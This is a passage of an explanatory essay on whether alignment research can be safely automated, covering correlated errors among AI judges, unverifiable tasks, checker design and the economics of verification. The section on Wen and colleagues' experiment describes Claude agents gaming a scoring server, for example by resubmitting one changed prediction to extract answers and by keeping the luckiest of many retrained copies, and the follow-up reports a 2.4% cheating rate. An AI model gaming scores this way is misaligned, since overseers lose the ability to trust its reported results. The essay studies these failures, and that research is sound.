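The argument is mainly about future systems. Bowkis and colleagues grant that many of current models' errors are fairly easy to catch, and that human research contains undetected errors too. But if the argument's last step is right, a low error rate isn't enough, because one bad estimate could leave no chance to make another.

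### How shared errors weaken evidence

Suppose researchers run five safety tests on a new model, and each test has a 10% chance of missing a dangerous model. If the tests fail independently, the chance that all five miss a dangerous model is 0.1⁵, or one in 100,000.

Now suppose there is a 5% chance that all five tests rest on the same false assumption, and that a dangerous model would then pass them all. Let r be each test's chance of misleading for any other reason. Then

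$$P(\text{all five mislead}) = 0.05 + 0.95\,r^5$$

If each test is still wrong 10% of the time overall, r must be about 5.3%. The chance that all five are wrong at once is then just over 5%, about 5,000 times higher than before, even though no single test has become less reliable.

The possibility of a shared flaw makes a large difference to the final estimate. If the researchers began with a 20% suspicion that the model was dangerous, and a safe model always passes, five independent passes would reduce the probability of danger to about one in 400,000. With the possible shared flaw, it would be about one in 81. Another 95 tests based on the same assumption would hardly change that, but one completely different kind of test that also passes a dangerous model 10% of the time would reduce it to about one in 800.

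In practice nobody knows the 5%. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of ten papers that all depend on one theory of how AI models come to behave as they do. If the theory is wrong, all ten could fail together. Researchers could simplify the calculation by asking an agent to pick out the few papers that matter most, but they would then depend on the agent's choice.

There is good evidence that AI systems share errors on ordinary tasks. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, studied ten AI judges and found an average correlation of 0.21 between the errors of any two. A standard formula turns this into an equivalent number of independent judges:

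$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\rho} = \frac{10}{1 + 9 \times 0.21} \approx 3.5$$

With the same correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would be worth fewer than five independent ones. In up to 28% of the comparisons by Hossain and colleagues, one system looked significantly better than another only because the analysis ignored shared errors.

Mixing models helps less than one might hope because their errors are correlated. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that this correlation is stronger among accurate models and among models from the same developer. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found correlated errors even between two different kinds of AI judge. Reading judgements from models' internal activity doesn't remove the problem. In *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026), these judgements were more accurate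 than the models' written answers, but their errors were at least as correlated (0.28 against 0.25).

Hossain and colleagues recommend using a small set of trusted examples to find out which mistakes the judges share. This is sensible for grading essays or code, but much harder to do for scheming, because nobody has a collection of powerful models known to be scheming or not scheming.

### Tasks that are unsafe to check

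People could observe the answers to some alignment questions only by taking an unacceptable risk. Charlie Griffin of the UK AI Security Institute discusses such questions in *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities*, where "capabilities" means what AI systems can do.

For comparison, Griffin considers training an AI system to make money. A developer could reward it for gains in a pretend trading account, then in a real one, and finally for raising a company's value. Each step gives more direct feedback but carries more financial and legal risk. A developer who loses money can still try again. Even a vague task, such as writing a good document about company culture, eventually affects profits.

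Alignment has no obvious machine check. Nobody can release a misaligned superintelligence (an AI system far more capable than people), watch the catastrophe and then correct the training. A safer measure is whether human experts like the research, but Griffin doubts that optimising for that is wise. Research that makes AI more capable could therefore move faster than research that makes it safe, even if the alignment problem is solvable.

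One reader replied that AI progress has been rapid but continuous, with smaller gaps between releases, so lessons from one model should mostly apply to the next. Griffin also treats the size of these steps as a central uncertainty. Small steps help if a failure first appears in a mild form, but much less if a model behaves well until it is powerful enough to stop doing so.

This kind of worry matters little for ordinary theorem proving, because a useless theorem does no great harm and mathematicians can correct the statement. Programmers can usually fix a bug in a later version. They can also recover most deleted branches, and Ben knows whether he needs his commit. The argument applies to this work when people use it as evidence about safety. For example, code for an experiment can pass every test but measure the wrong thing, and several safety results may then depend on it.

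Releasing a model is a kind of operational task. As with a force-push, the command succeeds whether or not the decision was right, but after a bad release there may be no backup to restore from.

### Starting with the research that people can check

In *Can we safely automate alignment research*, Carlsmith divides research by how people evaluate it:

| Kind of research | How people judge it | Example in alignment |
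| --- | --- | --- |
| "Number-go-up" | A score improves | Reducing how often a model cheats on tests |
| "Normal science" | Experiments, predictions and mathematics | Studying how a model's training affects its honesty |
| Conceptual research | People think and argue about it | Deciding which dangers a safety plan has to cover |

Because people judge conceptual research least reliably, Carlsmith proposes automating the experimental work first. AI systems could then run huge numbers of experiments on debate, how training carries over to new tasks, and ways to detect scheming. Better oversight methods would help people decide how far to trust AI with the conceptual work.

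The goal is an AI system that does alignment research as well as the best human experts. Carlsmith thinks such a system is easier to build safely than a superintelligence. He also expects companies to put a lot of effort into the same evaluation problems, because they want to automate biology and other sciences too. Checkable research also helps if the system might be scheming, because a good enough check doesn't depend on the system's honesty.

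Carlsmith acknowledges that a large team of untrained people probably couldn't judge a new result in string theory, however well AI systems debated it in front of them, and that human experts might be in the same position with more advanced AI research. Judging safety from the experimental evidence is also partly conceptual. Carlsmith is "cautiously optimistic" that reaching expert-level AI researchers won't require major advances of that kind.

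Carlsmith and Bowkis et al. largely agree about which work is hardest to judge, but Carlsmith is more hopeful that progress on the easier work will make the hardest work manageable in time.

### What AI researchers did with a score to optimise

Wen and colleagues ran the weak-to-strong experiment described earlier, in which Claude agents recovered 97% of the performance gap. The weak model had half a billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and the strong one had four billion. The main test was predicting which of two chat answers people preferred.

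Nine agents based on Claude Opus 4.6 worked in parallel for about 800 hours in total and shared findings in a forum. The correct answers stayed on the server that scored their predictions, but the agents found several ways to game the test:

- An agent could change a single prediction and submit the set again. If the score rose, the new answer was right, and if it fell, the old one was. Agents used this to extract the answers they were least sure about.
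- In an extreme case, an agent trained many copies of a model that differed only by chance, kept the one with the best score, and used it to train the next batch.
- On a mathematics version of the task, they noticed that the most common answer to a problem was often correct.
- On a programming version, they wrote and ran unit tests. This gave the right answers but made the weak model's supervision irrelevant, and that was what the experiment was meant to study.

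Limiting the number of submissions didn't stop the gaming unless the limit was very strict. The researchers therefore tested two of the methods on kinds of data the agents hadn't used to develop them. The best one worked on both mathematics and code, while the other worked on mathematics but failed on code. The team also applied one of the top methods to Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's own training system, but the gain was only half a point, too small to distinguish from chance. They tried it in only one simple way, so a better version might work.

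A follow-up, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), gave agents a wider set of problems. It had agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour in small models, including deception and flattery of the user's opinions. The best methods also improved results on a benchmark the agents never saw, and on models up to 4.7 times larger.

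For comparison, 28 experienced safety researchers each had up to eight hours to propose a method. The agents' best method did better on all seven problems the researchers worked on, after an average of 6.4 hours. Chen and colleagues point out that the conditions weren't equal. The human researchers couldn't revise their ideas after seeing results, and the agents' figure was the best of about 150 attempts.

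The team found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts (2.4%). In most of these, an agent resubmitted an unchanged method in case it scored higher by chance. One agent described this as "just a lottery on a fixed-quality model". But Claude Opus 4.8 also reviewed the suspicious cases, so the 2.4% would not include any cheating that the model tends to overlook.

The two experiments seem to give conflicting results on human guidance. In Wen and colleagues' experiment, agents did much better when each started from a different broad direction. In the follow-up, starting from a human researcher's idea made no difference, perhaps because those ideas were specific. Wen and colleagues also found that vague directions worked better than detailed ideas Claude had written in advance.

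These results make Carlsmith's first stage look realistic. They are weaker evidence about the second, because every problem came with a score. Proofs and code fit the first stage well, and some operational work could too. For example, agents could look for training methods that make other agents ask before deleting shared work, using practice repositories in which the researchers have decided who needs each branch. The researchers would still have to find out whether the trained agents kept asking when they worked in a real team.

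### The case for better specifications and checkers

If AI agents can optimise almost any score, what the score measures matters a great deal. Wen and colleagues conclude that a lack of good evaluations now holds back alignment research more than a lack of ideas does.

Chen and colleagues' scoring method shows what careful design can do. For each problem they used three to five benchmarks and combined the improvements with a geometric mean, which multiplies the k numbers and takes the kth root. Suppose a method closes 80% of the distance to a perfect score on two benchmarks and makes no progress on a third. The ordinary average is 53%, but the geometric mean is

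$$\sqrt[3]{0.8 \times 0.8 \times 0} = 0$$

An agent couldn't do well by improving on only some of the benchmarks. When the researchers had agents optimise for a single benchmark, the improvement didn't carry over to other tests.

Loopholes in a checker can also affect many attempts. Suppose a training run has 10,000 tasks, 1% of them have a loophole, and the model attempts each task 16 times on each of 20 passes. It then makes 32,000 attempts at tasks where it could pass by cheating. If the model carries habits from these tasks into work that nobody can check, fixing the loopholes protects that work too.

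The benefit of alignment effort varies a lot between domains. In mathematics, proof-checking kernels are already very reliable, so the greatest need is for people to read the statements and definitions. Programming has more to gain, because OpenAI judged about 30% of the tasks in a leading benchmark to be broken. For live systems, better specifications can cover known dangers, such as deleting another person's commits, but not agreements that a team made only in conversation.

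Software companies already have strong commercial reasons to improve checkers for code, so extra alignment funding may achieve more if it goes to tests for honesty or for staying within one's permissions. But nobody can write a test for an unknown failure. Chen and colleagues list failures that are new or were too rare in weaker models to attract attention, and their agents would have no test to optimise against. Proofs about AI systems' effects on the world are similarly limited because they cover only the dangers included in the world model.

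### Who will do the checking, and who pays?

Catalini, Hui and Wu approach the question as economists. In their model, a task has a cost to automate, c_A, and a cost for a person to verify, c_H:

$$c_A = \frac{\text{complexity}}{\text{computing power} \times \text{knowledge}} \qquad\qquad c_H = \text{wage} \times \frac{\text{time until the outcome is clear}}{\text{experience}}$$

Doubling the computing power halves the cost of doing the task but leaves the cost of checking it unchanged. A programmer sees a compiler error within milliseconds, while an investor may wait years to learn that a company was a bad investment. Experienced people can often spot problems sooner, but they charge more.

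These formulas are assumptions rather than measurements, and the one for checking probably overstates the cost of slow outcomes. It multiplies the whole waiting time by the expert's wage, but an expert can wait for a hundred outcomes at once. Catalini and colleagues justify charging for the whole wait by treating it as a period of liability, during which an undetected error can do harm. That liability is a real cost, but it needn't grow with the expert's wage.

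The model divides work into four zones. Here they are with made-up numbers for an economy of ten tasks:

| | People can afford to check it | People can't afford to check it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI can do it cheaply | Safe industrial zone: 3 tasks | Runaway risk zone: 3 tasks |
| AI can't do it cheaply | Human artisan zone: 3 tasks | Pure tacit zone: 1 task |

Catalini and colleagues measure the danger by the "measurability gap", the share of tasks AI can do cheaply minus the share people can afford to check. In this example both shares are 60%, so the gap is zero, yet three of the ten tasks are in the runaway risk zone. The share of tasks in that zone is a better measure, because people's ability to check work that AI can't do doesn't make the work it can do safer.

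Proving a stated theorem is in the safe zone unless the definitions are too long for anyone to read. Deleting one branch is also in the safe zone if the agent asks the branch's author. A thousand unattended deletions are more likely to be in the runaway risk zone, even though each one is the same kind of task as deleting one branch.

Companies may use AI in that zone anyway if someone else bears the losses. Suppose one deletion in 200 is wrong, each mistake costs a customer $1,000, and a check that catches every mistake costs $2. The expected loss is $5 per deletion, so the check is worth paying for. But if the company running the agent pays only a fifth of the damage, it expects to lose $1 per deletion and skips the check. Catalini and colleagues therefore want liability rules that make companies pay for failures, along with standard incident reports and records of what agents did.

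Liability suits operational tasks best, because the damage is often visible and measurable in money. People may still dispute who is to blame, as Crane and Railway did over the PocketOS deletion. Liability is a weak protection against the disasters that worry Bowkis and colleagues, because no company could pay for the damage.

The supply of reviewers may also shrink. People learn to judge work by doing it, and AI is taking over much of the work that beginners do. Catalini and colleagues call this the "missing junior loop" and cite a study that found a 16% relative fall in employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI. The fall was concentrated where AI replaces people's work instead of assisting it. This is early evidence that beginners have fewer jobs to learn in, but it doesn't yet show a shortage of experts. Simulated practice might replace some of the lost experience.

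Companies could have AI systems check each other instead. In *Seeing real value from AI depends on being able to verify*, Catalini tells Murray that this can create false confidence when the systems share assumptions, and research on AI judges supports that. AI reviewers are still useful, since ten judges worth only 3.5 independent ones are better than one. Catalini doesn't expect limits on automation to survive competition, and would rather invest in monitoring tools and bring people back in where they are needed.

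### Which disagreements could evidence settle?

Much of the dispute is factual, including whether lessons from today's models will apply to much more capable ones. Chen and colleagues suggest training a system to predict the next model's failures from what researchers knew about the previous one. The failures of past models are already known, so researchers could check how often such predictions would have been right. A good record would strengthen Carlsmith's case, though it couldn't rule out a sudden change later.

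Researchers can also test whether oversight methods work on research that is hard to judge. Bowkis and colleagues suggest using tasks that experts can judge easily but other people can't, so that the experts' verdicts can serve as the answer key. They also suggest using completed research projects that are too recent to be in a model's training data. Similar experiments could measure how well AI systems combine pieces of evidence that share errors.

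The value of fixing flawed checkers depends partly on how much dishonesty spreads from them to other work, which is also a factual question. Researchers could use employment data and studies of how many errors reviewers miss to judge whether companies are running short of capable reviewers.

Even if everyone agreed on these facts, some disagreements about where effort matters most would remain. Suppose one project would prevent 1,000 recoverable deletions a year and another would reduce the chance of an irreversible disaster from 2% to 1.9%. The choice between them depends on how much weight someone gives to rare catastrophes.

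People also differ in how much risk of failure they will accept in research. Chen and colleagues' agents produced useful methods within days, whereas Anthropic had almost no success in 2025 with oversight of hard fuzzy tasks. One funder might reasonably fund the work that is succeeding. Another might put more money into the fuzzy tasks, because commercial pressure is less likely to produce a solution, which may be needed before the first irreversible mistake.
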